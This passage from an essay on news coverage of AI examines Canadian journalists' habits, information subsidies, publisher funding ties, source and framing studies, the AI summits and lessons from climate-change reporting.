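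The reporter then needs someone to explain the technology. In the factory story, the company's own managers did this. They said they had spent a year training a system to run every setting on the production line and would switch it on any day. When the reporter went to see them, they admitted it was not ready.

Few reporters have the time or money for such a visit. A freelancer told the academics interviewing him that they would spend many months on their question, while he would write a 1,000-word column on it in two days for $200. If an article is due tomorrow, he said, he calls people already in his contacts, who answer the phone and whose views he can predict. He did not think a reporter covering a new mapping app would call an ethicist about its possible effects. Another freelancer found it hard to stay critical when talking to someone like Bengio, who explains things well and knows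 far more than any reporter. The person who explains the technology also influences which questions seem sensible, so a dispute can drop out of the coverage even if nobody misleads anyone.

Reporters' own tastes partly shape the angle of their stories. People who choose to write about technology tend to like it, and one interviewee estimated that 90% of the coverage he saw presented it with a "wow". A journalist with more than twenty years' experience said that colleagues are much alike and come to know what counts as news without discussing it. Space is also limited. Another interviewee complained that every article about AI has to start again from the basics, which leaves no room for deeper or more complicated subjects. This would make the argument over GPT-6 Astra very hard to cover, because readers can't follow it without knowing how companies monitor their models.

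The last step is deciding whether to publish. The reporter wrote an article about the factory that had not switched on its system, but held it back, hoping the company would get it running. When he called again in 2021, the system still was not running. Meanwhile, he and his colleagues had grown tired of the nonsense and decided to insist on concrete examples. They wrote little because they found few. He published the story after his interview with the researchers, with the failures in its final section.

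His newsroom had become sceptical about AI, so it published fewer articles about it rather than critical ones. Readers saw less hype, but they did not learn that the promises had failed. Something similar happened with Element AI. One interviewee said that several journalists knew the company had no working product while coverage was still favourable, and the tone changed only when an American company bought it at a low price in late 2020. Blottière gives this change more weight. He concludes that the lack of results soon drew attention to AI's failures, and that these episodes forced its promoters to adjust. The two accounts use the same interviews and differ mainly in emphasis.

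A warning about future AI is hard to report for the same reason as the factory system that never started. Nothing has happened yet, so there is no obvious day to print the warning.

### Why reporters keep these habits

The simplest explanation is money. According to Dandurand and colleagues, Canadian newspapers' revenue fell from $4.9 billion in 2008 to $1.9 billion in 2020, while the number of full-time journalists fell from 13,500 to 10,500. Facebook and Google took much of the advertising. Under these conditions, anyone who can give reporters usable material at little cost has an advantage.

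In *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982), the American communication scholar Oscar Gandin called this an information subsidy. A source who wants to influence a decision pays to make certain information easy for others to use. Examples include press releases, briefings, ready-made charts and experts who call back within the hour. The information may be accurate, but the subsidy works because checking the information or finding a rival account takes a reporter more work than using it.

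Lewis, Williams and Franklin at Cardiff University reported in 2008 that 60% of the articles they sampled from British national newspapers came wholly or mainly from news agencies or public relations. They could trace about one in five mainly to public relations. A 2014 BMJ study by Sumner and colleagues compared 462 university press releases about health research with the resulting news stories. When a release drew a causal claim from a study that had found only a correlation, 81% of the news stories did the same, compared with 18% when the release did not exaggerate. The comparison is observational, but the large gap suggests that much of the exaggeration readers blame on journalists began in press offices.

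The Canadian report includes a clear example of a subsidy. Quebec's government set up a non-profit, Forum IA Québec, to promote the use of AI in the province. The non-profit commissioned a study that ranked Quebec among the world's leaders in AI and gave the government's strategy a high mark, and La Presse reported the ranking. Mahdi Khelfaoui, a specialist in measuring science, then argued in an opinion piece that the indicators were invalid or absurd. For instance, high public spending had counted towards the strategy's mark. His rebuttal contained more analysis than the ranking, but it was published as opinion while the ranking was published as news.

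People who warn about AI can supply subsidies too. A reporter could quote the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 in full and explain it in an afternoon. Gandin's theory predicts that coverage will favour whoever makes the reporter's work easiest, not that it will be optimistic or quiet. Technology companies can usually do this every week, but their critics only occasionally. This would help explain the industry-led coverage that Nielsen describes. He also quotes Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and critic of the industry, who asked why news organisations promote AI in each boom without looking up what they wrote in the last one, a search that would also take reporters time.

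### Money from AI companies and from people who fear AI

Some publishers now have direct financial ties to the AI companies they cover, and others have sued them. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, agreed in May 2024 to license its journalism to OpenAI, and the Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In November 2024, the publishers of the Globe and Mail and the Toronto Star, two of the five publications in the Canadian study, joined other Canadian news organisations in suing OpenAI, a leading subject of the two papers' AI coverage.

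A publisher that licenses its work to an AI company has a reason to want the company to prosper, while one that sues has a reason to want the public to think badly of it. It is much less clear whether these interests influence reporters. In May 2024, the day its parent company announced a deal with OpenAI, the Atlantic published an article by one of its editors that called such arrangements a devil's bargain, so a deal does not silence everyone. But this kind of pressure would probably keep reporters from proposing some stories, as happens when a reporter guesses that readers will not care, and published articles cannot reveal those missing stories.

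Even before the licensing deals, publishers had business partners that were also sources for their reporting. Dandurand and colleagues note that by 2021 Facebook was paying Canadian publishers for links to their articles, on terms that neither side disclosed. Joëlle Pineau, co-director of Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal, appeared in 30 of the articles they collected. Dandurand and colleagues offer no evidence that the payments affected any of these articles.

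Philanthropic money influences coverage differently. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters, many early in their careers, to work in newsrooms such as Time's. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also spent heavily on research into catastrophic risks from AI. A fellowship gives reporters time to learn the subject and find other sources, which the $200 freelancer lacked. It also gives people who take these risks seriously a say in how many reporters cover them. Tarbell says its funders have no control over the journalism. That protects individual stories, but funders have already influenced coverage by paying for an AI reporter rather than a housing reporter. Critics who think the press inflames fear of AI have a fair point here, as do critics of the licensing deals.

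Some of this money supports coverage of AI issues other than extinction. The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit, funds reporting on how governments and companies use AI. For its *From Hype to Reality* (2025), researchers interviewed 12 AI experts in the summer of 2024, surveyed 90 people and tracked the volume of AI news. Their goals included understanding the "central messages that need to be communicated" about accountability and AI's social and economic effects. A funder with those priorities will probably support more stories about biased software than about loss of control. Philanthropy may therefore bring the dispute between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about future ones into newsrooms.

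A researcher could test whether any of this money affects reporting by comparing a newsroom's coverage before and after a deal or fellowship with coverage over the same period in similar newsrooms that had neither. Reporters' own claims that the money does or doesn't influence them are weak evidence.

### Five recommendations

Dandurand and colleagues end with advice to newsrooms:

1. Invest in technology journalism, and be wary of naive economic framing.
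2. Avoid treating AI as prophecy. Separate what systems do now from forecasts, and ask for evidence.
3. Follow the money, especially public money.
4. Quote a wider range of sources than AI researchers and their institutions.
5. Encourage reporters, newsrooms and data teams to work together.

The researchers did not test these, but there is some evidence from elsewhere, and the fourth has the best support. In January 2017 the BBC programme Outside Source began to count the men and women among its contributors. Women made up 39% at the start and half within four months. Ed Yong, then a science writer at the Atlantic, found that women were about a quarter of the people he quoted. He reached roughly half by spending about 15 more minutes per article looking for sources. Journalists can therefore change whom they quote quickly and with little effort once somebody counts. It is harder to judge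 whether a programme has enough dissenters, because its staff would first have to decide which dissenters deserve a place. The Canadian team planned a database of social scientists who study AI. That would probably improve coverage of surveillance and inequality, but it would do less for coverage of a dispute among computer scientists about controlling advanced models.

There is at least a striking example of the fifth. In 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores that a commercial program had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county to predict whether they would reoffend. Its reporters and data specialists found that the program wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company disputed this evidence, and the argument led to substantial academic work on what fairness in such a program could mean.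 Producing such evidence about frontier AI would be harder, since journalists seldom get access to an unreleased model or a company's internal tests.

Reporting on the money behind AI also produced results during the period the Canadian study covered. The Globe and Mail obtained a document about the sale of Element AI and reported that the founders' stakes had lost most of their value. The first recommendation faces a funding problem, since La Presse's technology section closed for lack of advertisers. A newsroom that follows the recommendation needs subscribers, donors or a public subsidy to pay for the work.

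The second recommendation would be awkward to apply to coverage of frontier risk. The researchers had in mind promises such as a "fourth industrial revolution", but a forecast that AI will escape human control is also a claim about the future. An editor who applied the rule evenly would cut some of the hype and some of the warnings, but might still print a warning based on tests of current models. That seems a sensible standard, though it would satisfy neither people who want more coverage of extinction nor people who want none.

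### What interviews cannot show

The 14 journalists described their habits from memory, over a period of up to nine years, and their accounts may differ from what they did. Blottière acknowledges that the pandemic made it hard to watch journalists at work, and that his thesis sometimes blurs what reporters do with what they think they do. Observers in a newsroom might have noticed stories that were dropped after a short conversation nobody remembered afterwards. The interviews also leave out most of the people the journalists dealt with, such as the press officers who sent the material and the critics who waited for a call.

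The interviewers may have influenced some of the answers. One journalist said he tried to place himself between people who thought AI would change everything and critics like Gingras. When a researcher pressed him on whether some questions should have had more room, he agreed that the press could have been more critical of what it was told. That may well be his considered view, but he may also have been politely agreeing with academics who plainly held it.

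The journalists rarely brought up frontier risk. Dandurand and colleagues sorted the controversies they raised into three tiers by frequency. The top tier included privacy, self-driving cars, bias and surveillance, while artificial general intelligence was in the bottom tier with robots, elections and climate change. The interviews took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the journalists' sense of which disputes matter has probably changed since.

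Reporters most often said that readers would not be interested, and this is the reason that interviews are least able to test. One interviewee called it a chicken-and-egg problem. Newspapers give technology little space because they think few readers want to read about it, and readers may not want to because they have seen so little good coverage. A reporter can truthfully say he dropped a story for lack of interest without knowing whether readers would have been interested if he had printed it.

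## Who is quoted and how AI is framed

Researchers in Britain, the United States, Chile and elsewhere have counted the sources journalists quote and the ways they frame AI, which checks part of what journalists recall about their habits. Most of these studies found that people from companies get more space than any other group. This is limited evidence about disputes over risk, because the counts usually record where people work and not what they said.

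### Company voices

The usual baseline is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study in which Brennen and Nielsen examined 760 articles that six mainstream British outlets published over eight months. Nearly 60% of the articles were about a company's products, projects or announcements. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, about twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. They concluded that the coverage treated AI mainly as a private commercial concern and played down what public action could do.

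Academics are a limited counterweight to industry voices in the news, because those with company ties get most of the mentions. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a follow-up from the Reuters Institute, counted mentions of the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States across 114 news outlets from 1980 to September 2019. The 16% with company ties received 64.8% of the mentions. They had 18.3% of the academic citations, so their standing among colleagues does not explain the attention. Twelve people received 64.1% of all mentions, and more than half of the specialists in each country received none.

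The cause could run either way, since companies have large press offices that promote their researchers but also hire academics who are already well known. Reporters' shortcuts concentrate coverage further on the same people. One British tabloid reporter admitted to reworking quotations from other outlets' stories, so a researcher who appears in the news once is likely to appear again.

In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) analysed a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Although the Times was by then suing OpenAI and Microsoft, 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Civil society organisations accounted for 3.5% of the people mentioned. Barakat also noticed that reporters called company insiders "AI experts" but called a professor at Berkeley an "outside expert".

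The pattern in Chile is broadly similar. In *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism*, Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues (2025) used software to sort 6,784 items published in four newspapers between 2008 and 2023 into 30 topics. Seven topics about industry, such as stock markets and investment, made up about 24% of the material, and four about the state and politics made up about 13%. Among the 145 people and organisations the team tracked, American technology companies dominated the foreign names, while universities and civil society groups were prominent among the Chilean ones. Chilean companies rarely appeared. Newspapers in a country that imports most of its AI may therefore depend on companies that their reporters can seldom visit or question.

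Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) found a shift away from this pattern in 5,846 articles from the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the release of ChatGPT. Coverage rose tenfold, focused more on experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely with danger. This does not necessarily contradict Barakat's result, because many of the people reporters call experts work for companies.

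Brennen and Nielsen counted distinct sources in six British outlets, whereas Barakat counted people quoted in one American newspaper. The difference between their figures, 33% for 2018 and 67% for 2024, therefore doesn't show that industry's share of sources doubled. Nobody has applied a single method to the same newspapers over the whole period.

### Coding one article

Suppose a newspaper reports on Lark, the imaginary model that critics fear could help an untrained person make a virus. The headline is "Northfield to launch Lark despite engineer's warning", and the article quotes six people. A coder records each person's affiliation, as in most of these studies. The last column adds information that the studies usually leave out.

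| Person quoted | What the person says | Affiliation | Position on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield's chief executive | Lark is the most thoroughly tested model the company has made | Industry | Reassures |
| A safety engineer at Northfield | The testers skipped the hardest laboratory steps | Industry | Warns |
| An analyst at a bank | Lark could double Northfield's revenue | Industry | Takes none |
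| A university biologist who advises Northfield for a fee | Lark adds little to what a good library offers | University | Reassures |
| A former Northfield researcher, now at a non-profit | The company should delay the launch | Civil society | Warns |
| The technology minister | The launch is good for the country | Government | Reassures |

The result is 50% industry, which a researcher might cite as another example of company dominance, but that 50% includes an engineer who is one of the two people warning readers about Lark. If the editor replaced the engineer with a Northfield press officer, the figure would stay at 50% and half of the dissent would disappear. If the engineer resigned the night before publication, industry's share would fall to 33%, although readers would learn the same thing about Lark.

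Other decisions about how to classify sources matter too. Barakat's category, commercial technology, would leave out the bank analyst. The Reuters Institute's researchers would count the biologist as having industry ties, but a simpler scheme would treat her as an independent academic.

These problems are serious for frontier risk because many of the best-known people warning about it work or have worked for AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google until May 2023, when he resigned to speak freely about the dangers of AI. A count by affiliation would classify the executives who signed the extinction statement that month as industry voices, along with Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic when he gave his odds of extinction.

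Vicsek and colleagues classified sources better than most, putting former employees in a separate category and checking whether the people in an article had a stake in the product under discussion. Three-quarters of their 208 articles from American newspapers cited somebody from a company, while only 35 cited a politician or official, 32 a former employee and eight an activist. Articles that cited current company staff stressed AI's benefits in 51% of cases and its drawbacks in 30%, compared with 31% and 56% for articles that cited former employees. Few articles cited former employees, but the difference suggests that a study that counts current and former staff together as industry would miss some of the criticism.

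In these newspapers, 63% of the articles that cited officials stressed costs. In Canada, by contrast, ministers were investing public money in AI and promoting it to reporters. Government sources seem to cool or heat a dispute depending on what the government wants at the time, as Bennett's indexing hypothesis would predict.

Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake. Part of this gap probably comes from the assignment, because an editor who asks for a launch story will get both company sources and good news. Even among the articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% in the New York Times stressed costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal, because Times reporters more often added criticism of their own, which a count of sources would miss.

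### How an economic frame ends an argument about risk

The communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in 1993 that a frame defines a problem, explains its cause, judges it and suggests a remedy. A reporter who uses an economic frame can change all four without contradicting anyone. For example, two reporters might write about Lark in the same week, one for the science desk and one for the business desk.

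| | Science desk | Business desk |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Lark might help somebody make a virus | Local firms might fall behind foreign competitors |
| Question | Should Northfield release it? | How soon can customers have it, and at what price? |
| People to call | Biologists, security officials | Investors, customers, the technology minister |
| Useful evidence | Trials with untrained volunteers | Sales forecasts, rivals' release dates |
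| The biologists' warning | The subject of the story | A possible cause of delay |

The business reporter has moved from asking whether to asking how fast, which rules out "never" as an answer. This also changes whom the reporter has reason to quote. A biologist knows about viruses but has no special knowledge of sales, so a reporter writing about growth has no reason to call her. She drops out of the story without anyone silencing her or showing that she is wrong. To get back in, she would have to argue in business terms, perhaps by estimating what an outbreak would cost or asking whether Northfield has insurance.

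This is Pinch and Bijker's closure by redefinition, and an ordinary newsroom decision about which desk gets a story is enough to produce it. Such decisions are common. Canada's French-language newspapers ran a third of their AI articles in the business pages. In Chile, the financial daily Diario Financiero gave more space to investment and stock markets than the other three newspapers did, while La Tercera gave more to government and philosophy. Of the three American newspapers Vicsek studied, the business-minded Wall Street Journal published almost half of the articles. It stressed benefits in 58% of its articles and costs in 27%, whereas the Washington Post stressed benefits in 29% and costs in half.

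Articles that frame AI in economic terms can still be critical. The Wall Street Journal was no more prone to hype than the other two newspapers, and some of its articles attacked the hype. Business reporters also expose risks that matter to investors, and a falling share price can change a company's behaviour faster than a critical editorial. Stories about AI and jobs are economic stories too, and many are bleak. An economic frame can therefore end debate about whether to build a system while starting debates about who profits and who gets laid off. Catastrophic risk is harder to cover this way because most of the people who would suffer are neither customers nor shareholders, so their losses don't appear in the company's accounts.

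None of these studies shows that a frame ended a particular dispute. To show that, a researcher would have to follow one argument through several years of coverage and note when the question changed and who stopped appearing. Comparing existing studies helps little because each team makes up its own list of frames. To make comparison easier, Graves-Sandriman (2026) proposes four standard categories (conceptualisation, newness, user experience and evaluation) in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* and applies them to British coverage of big data and generative AI.

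### The summits, from safety to opportunity

Governments also shifted their public emphasis from safety towards opportunity. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Seoul summit six months later added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, although sixteen companies also signed safety commitments there. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity and not about safety. India called its meeting in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit.

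By the Paris summit, the main question at the summits had become who would build AI and who would benefit, although nobody had refuted the Bletchley declaration. Experts still disagreed widely about the loss of human control, according to the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which came out days before Paris. A few days after the Paris summit, Britain, which had started the series, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

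This is an unusually clear example of reframing but weak evidence about journalism, because the governments changed the subject themselves. A reporter who wrote about investment at the Paris summit was describing the event accurately. No known study has measured how newspapers covered the summit series, and the main studies of AI news end too early to help. The Chilean articles end in 2023, and the two largest studies of AI risks in the news end in October 2024, four months before Paris.

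A useful study would compare coverage of the Paris summit in newspapers from the same country. If business reporters left out the safety researchers who attended and science reporters did not, then newsroom decisions, and not only the governments' change of agenda, would have shaped the coverage. If every newspaper left them out, the governments' agenda would be the simpler explanation.

The people who warn about AI have also changed their language. Freethink reports that campaigners responded to a shift in the mood around AI, from threat to opportunity, by talking less about extinction and more about national security and "catastrophic dual-use" technology. A news search for "existential risk" would therefore show a decline even if the same people were making much the same argument in different words.

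### Where extinction ranks among the risks

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list every harmful effect of AI that each article mentioned and sort the effects into categories. The shares below are based on the 16,312 articles that mentioned at least one harm, and an article can appear in several rows.

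| Category | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual images, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

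Existential risk ranks fifth of six and appears in fewer than 3% of all the articles collected. The period includes the spring of 2023, when talk of extinction peaked, so these figures are evidence that doomsday stories did not dominate AI coverage as a whole.

They also allow a rough test of Weiss-Blatt's complaint that talk of extinction crowds out other harms. Bias and discrimination appeared in 13% of the articles that mentioned a harm, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Environmental harm appeared about a quarter as often as existential risk. The complaint therefore fits environmental harm better than discrimination, although low coverage of data centres could have causes unrelated to talk of extinction.

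The ranking has several limits. The team began with twelve categories and dropped six because the model sorted them too unreliably, so fifth place is out of the six that remained, not all the risks in the news. They could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free sites. Their categories also split up frontier risk. An article about a chatbot that explains how to build a biological weapon belongs under content safety, as does one about fake nude pictures of celebrities. The existential share therefore understates coverage of frontier risk, and the published categories give no way to tell by how much.

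Article counts also don't measure how much people read. According to Freethink, a Guardian writer said his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as the companion article on best cases. Ian Hogarth's essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read piece on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. These are anecdotes from people with successful articles, but they suggest that 7% of articles could account for a good deal more than 7% of the reading.

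*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study by the same three researchers, covers six countries over the same months. It uses the seven categories of a risk list compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The list has no separate category for extinction, which falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations" along with chatbots that work badly. In the United States, this category appeared in 20% of the articles that mentioned a harm, compared with 37% for socioeconomic and environmental harms and 31% for malicious use.

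Within the same category, right-leaning American outlets wrote about mass harm and the loss of control over civilisation, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. The malicious use category is even less informative about catastrophe. Right-leaning outlets' articles in it were mostly complaints that governments or companies were making AI "woke", and left-leaning outlets' articles were mostly about the spread of extremist content. Although 31% of articles dealt with malicious use, only a very few concerned terrorists and biological weapons, the danger that worries Lark's critics.

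Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles from before ChatGPT. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned mass job losses. The most common complaint, found in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Terms such as "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and reporters who used them were usually criticising them.

Extinction therefore seems to have gone from near absence to a regular but minor place in AI news. But both of Allaham's studies pool almost three years of articles into single percentages, which can't show whether coverage cooled over time. A subject that filled the news in May 2023 and had vanished by October 2024 could produce the same 7% as one that appeared steadily every month.

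### More stories, a smaller share

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses news reports to track AI incidents over time. On its monitor's public page, the OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can happen if total AI coverage grows faster than incident coverage. For example, if newspapers ran 1,000 AI stories in one year, 100 of them about incidents, and 4,000 the next year, 320 of them about incidents, the number of incident stories would more than triple while their share fell from 10% to 8%.

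People who think newspapers frighten the public can cite the 320 stories, while those who think newspapers cool debate can cite the 8% share. The better measure depends on the effect in question. The total is probably more relevant to whether voters think about AI risk at all, because readers see individual stories and don't calculate their share of coverage. The share may matter more to how voters think of AI, because someone who reads twelve product stories for every story about harm will naturally think of AI as a product.

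The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the reports into 14 themes, among them synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. Some themes took a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking one, and others came and went, so a single trend line for "AI risk" would hide these differences. Booth (2026) reports in Time that entries in the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, also grew, by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Without the total number of AI stories, these counts cannot show whether newspapers paid proportionately more attention to harm.

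Neither source captures much of the argument over frontier risk. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system causes actual harm. A chatbot leaking medical records qualifies, but a warning by eight biologists does not, because the illness they warn of has not occurred. The monitor also covers hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. A dispute among experts may not count as an event, however, so the monitor's totals could double even if the dispute disappeared from the news.

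### Alarm and drama

The best quantitative support for the claim that the press inflames fear comes from Britain. *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) sorts 671 newspaper headlines from January to May 2023 by theme. The largest group, with 248 headlines or 37%, conveyed "impending danger", and another 26% explained what the technology was. Positive headlines made up 13%, the figure Freethink cites. May had five times as many headlines as January, and the theme of danger was common in both left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers.

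This result does not depend on a handful of tabloids. The Columbia Journalism Review collected similar headlines from that period, including one that quoted the "godfather of AI" on how AI could kill humans with no way to stop it. These headlines are evidence against the claim that newspapers simply promoted AI in 2023.

Still, the 37% figure is looser than it sounds. "Impending danger" includes disruption of any kind, and one of the three examples Roe and Perkins discuss is about robots taking jobs. Editors also write headlines to attract attention, and the text below is often calmer. The study covered five months when ChatGPT was new and coverage was growing fast, so it cannot show what happened after that surge. Data collection ended on 30 May, the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction.

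In the other two examples, the alarm came from people who are industry sources by affiliation. In one, Elon Musk announces a rival to ChatGPT and warns of "annihilation" in the same headline. In the other, an unnamed "boss" warns that AI could do significant harm. The same article can therefore support both the finding that industry dominates AI news and the finding that AI news is alarming. Roe and Perkins cite the 2018 British study, the usual evidence that industry leads AI coverage, as showing that newspapers favoured sensational stories about existential threats over more urgent dangers.

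In the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, by contrast, João Magalhães and Rik Smit found more tension and uncertainty than hype in coverage of AI. They closely read the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. Reporters compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change, and described a struggle among governments, companies, experts and citizens. This counts against any simple version of the claim that journalism cools debate, because readers of these newspapers would almost certainly have noticed that people disagreed about AI.

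But the two researchers also found that the dramatic coverage shared an assumption, which they call "open-ended technological inevitability". It took for granted that AI would transform society and treated only the manner as uncertain. Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of the largest technology companies by presenting AI this way, and that they should have given more room to people who call for radical resistance to it. If he is right, frightening coverage can have the same effect as an economic frame. Readers learn that AI may be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, but also that nobody can stop it, so whether to build it is no longer up for debate.

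It may have been reasonable to forecast that AI development would inevitably continue, though. Several companies and at least two governments were racing to build more capable systems, and a reporter who wrote that the race would probably continue was not taking sides. The question of whether to continue had not disappeared from the news either. The open letter that framed months of coverage in 2023 asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months, but they did not. A researcher could follow coverage of that demand from the letter to the Paris summit to see whether reporters dropped it while its supporters were still making it, or only after politicians had stopped responding.

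## Climate coverage as a long-run comparison

Researchers have followed one argument about climate change through decades of news, which nobody has done for AI. They have coded newspaper articles dating back to 1988, matched press releases from as early as 1985 with the stories that used them, and compared coverage with years of opinion polls.

The record of climate coverage mostly documents false balance rather than cooling, though people who think the press mishandles AI often cite it. False balance means giving opposing sides equal weight when the evidence strongly favours one. It kept a dispute about climate in the news after scientists had largely settled it, whereas cooling would remove a dispute from the news while it was still open. Editors need to know which problem they have, because the usual remedy for false balance is to quote fewer dissenters, which would cause cooling in an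 open dispute.

### Equal space for unequal sides

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled 636 of the 3,543 news stories about global warming that ran in the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal between 1988 and 2002. For each story about the causes of warming, they judged how much weight it gave to human activity and how much to the view that natural variation explained all the warming. They compared the coverage with the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

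Of the 340 stories about causes, 53% gave the two views roughly equal attention. Another 35% reported both but emphasised the human contribution, an approach the researchers considered closest to the scientific position. The rest were split almost evenly between stories that mentioned only the human contribution and stories that stressed doubts about it.

Balance appeals to reporters because, on deadline, they can seldom check a scientific claim but can usually find somebody who disputes it. In 1995 a Washington Post story about a climate conference reported the fears of the president of the Maldives, whose country was threatened by rising seas. It then quoted an astrophysicist at a London weather-forecasting firm, who expected that by 2000 the theory of man-made warming would look like the century's biggest scientific gaffe. The story gave no indication of how many scientists were on each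 side.

The timing of the change is more relevant to AI than the totals. In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised the human contribution. The NASA scientist James Hansen had testified to Congress about it, North America had suffered a severe drought, and George H. W. Bush had promised during his presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". By the second half of 1990 balanced stories had become the norm. The scientific case had not weakened, but Bush's government was resisting mandatory cuts in emissions, a small group of sceptics had become regular sources, and officials had overtaken scientists as the people newspapers cited most. Bennett's indexing hypothesis predicts this sequence.

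Organised campaigning, as well as newsroom habits, shaped climate coverage. In 1998 the press obtained a draft plan by a group of oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations. The plan budgeted $600,000 for media relations, and success was to be judged partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. Climate is therefore an awkward test of a claim about routine journalism, because some sources were deliberately exploiting the routine and nobody knows how the same newspapers would have covered the subject without them.

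Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 stories about what to do, and 78% gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from voluntary to mandatory and from cautious to urgent. They counted this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate action. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that false balance was a real problem but objected that the study conflated what the science says with what ought to be done. This is a good objection, because physicists can calculate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes but have no special authority over whether a government should tax petrol to prevent it. Reporting several views on the tax is ordinary political journalism, so the 53% is much better evidence of false balance than the 78%.

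Even the 53% covers some years when some balance was defensible. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC was certain that rising emissions would warm the planet. But it said that the warming so far was about as large as natural variability, and that scientists were unlikely to detect the human effect unequivocally for a decade or more. It reported a "discernible" human influence only in its second report, five years later. A journalist who quoted scientists on both sides about whether the human effect was already visible was describing something close to an open question in 1991, but not in 2001.

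How much damage the balanced stories did is also uncertain. Northwestern University (2022) reported research showing that false balance can lead audiences to doubt a scientific consensus. But Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) cited surveys in which most Americans accepted the consensus on warming even after a decade of balanced coverage. Both findings can be true if the coverage made some people doubt the consensus but not most.

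### Less false balance, but little about what experts think

False balance later became much less common. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 articles that conveyed a view on the causes of climate change, 90% reflected the scientific consensus. Under 6% gave human and natural causes equal weight, and about 4% dismissed the human role or denied that the climate was changing.

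Accuracy varied with events and between newspapers. It was lowest in 2010, at 82%, after hackers published emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia and sceptics presented them as a scandal. It peaked at 96% in 2015, the year of the Paris climate agreement. Three conservative newspapers, Canada's National Post, Australia's Daily Telegraph and Britain's Daily Mail, scored between 71% and 73%, while the Toronto Star reached 97%.

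The fall from 53% to 6% measures the change only roughly, because the later study covered a different set of newspapers and included letters and editorials. But both studies covered the New York Times and the Washington Post, and in the later one false balance appeared in 7% and 4% of their relevant articles, respectively. McAllister and colleagues argue that it is time to retire the claim that balanced coverage still dominates. Other researchers had cited the 2004 study 808 times since 2016, often as evidence about the present. Anyone who uses climate coverage to show that newspapers cannot change their habits is also relying on outdated evidence, although the later study does not establish why they changed.

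A less familiar result of the 2021 study is that 2,194 of the articles, or 45%, conveyed no view about what causes climate change. Many only mentioned the subject in passing, but others, such as articles on how to adapt to climate change, were about it and still left out its cause.

Merkley (2020), in *Are Experts (News)Worthy*, found a similar gap on a much larger scale, in more than 280,000 news stories on ten issues where scientists or economists largely agree. The stories usually favoured the arguments that experts supported, and they quoted contrarian experts only occasionally. But they seldom reported what experts said on the points of agreement, and even less often reported that the experts agreed. According to Merkley's thesis, *When experts talk, does anyone listen*, the few mentions of agreement typically appeared among politicians' claims and counter-claims.

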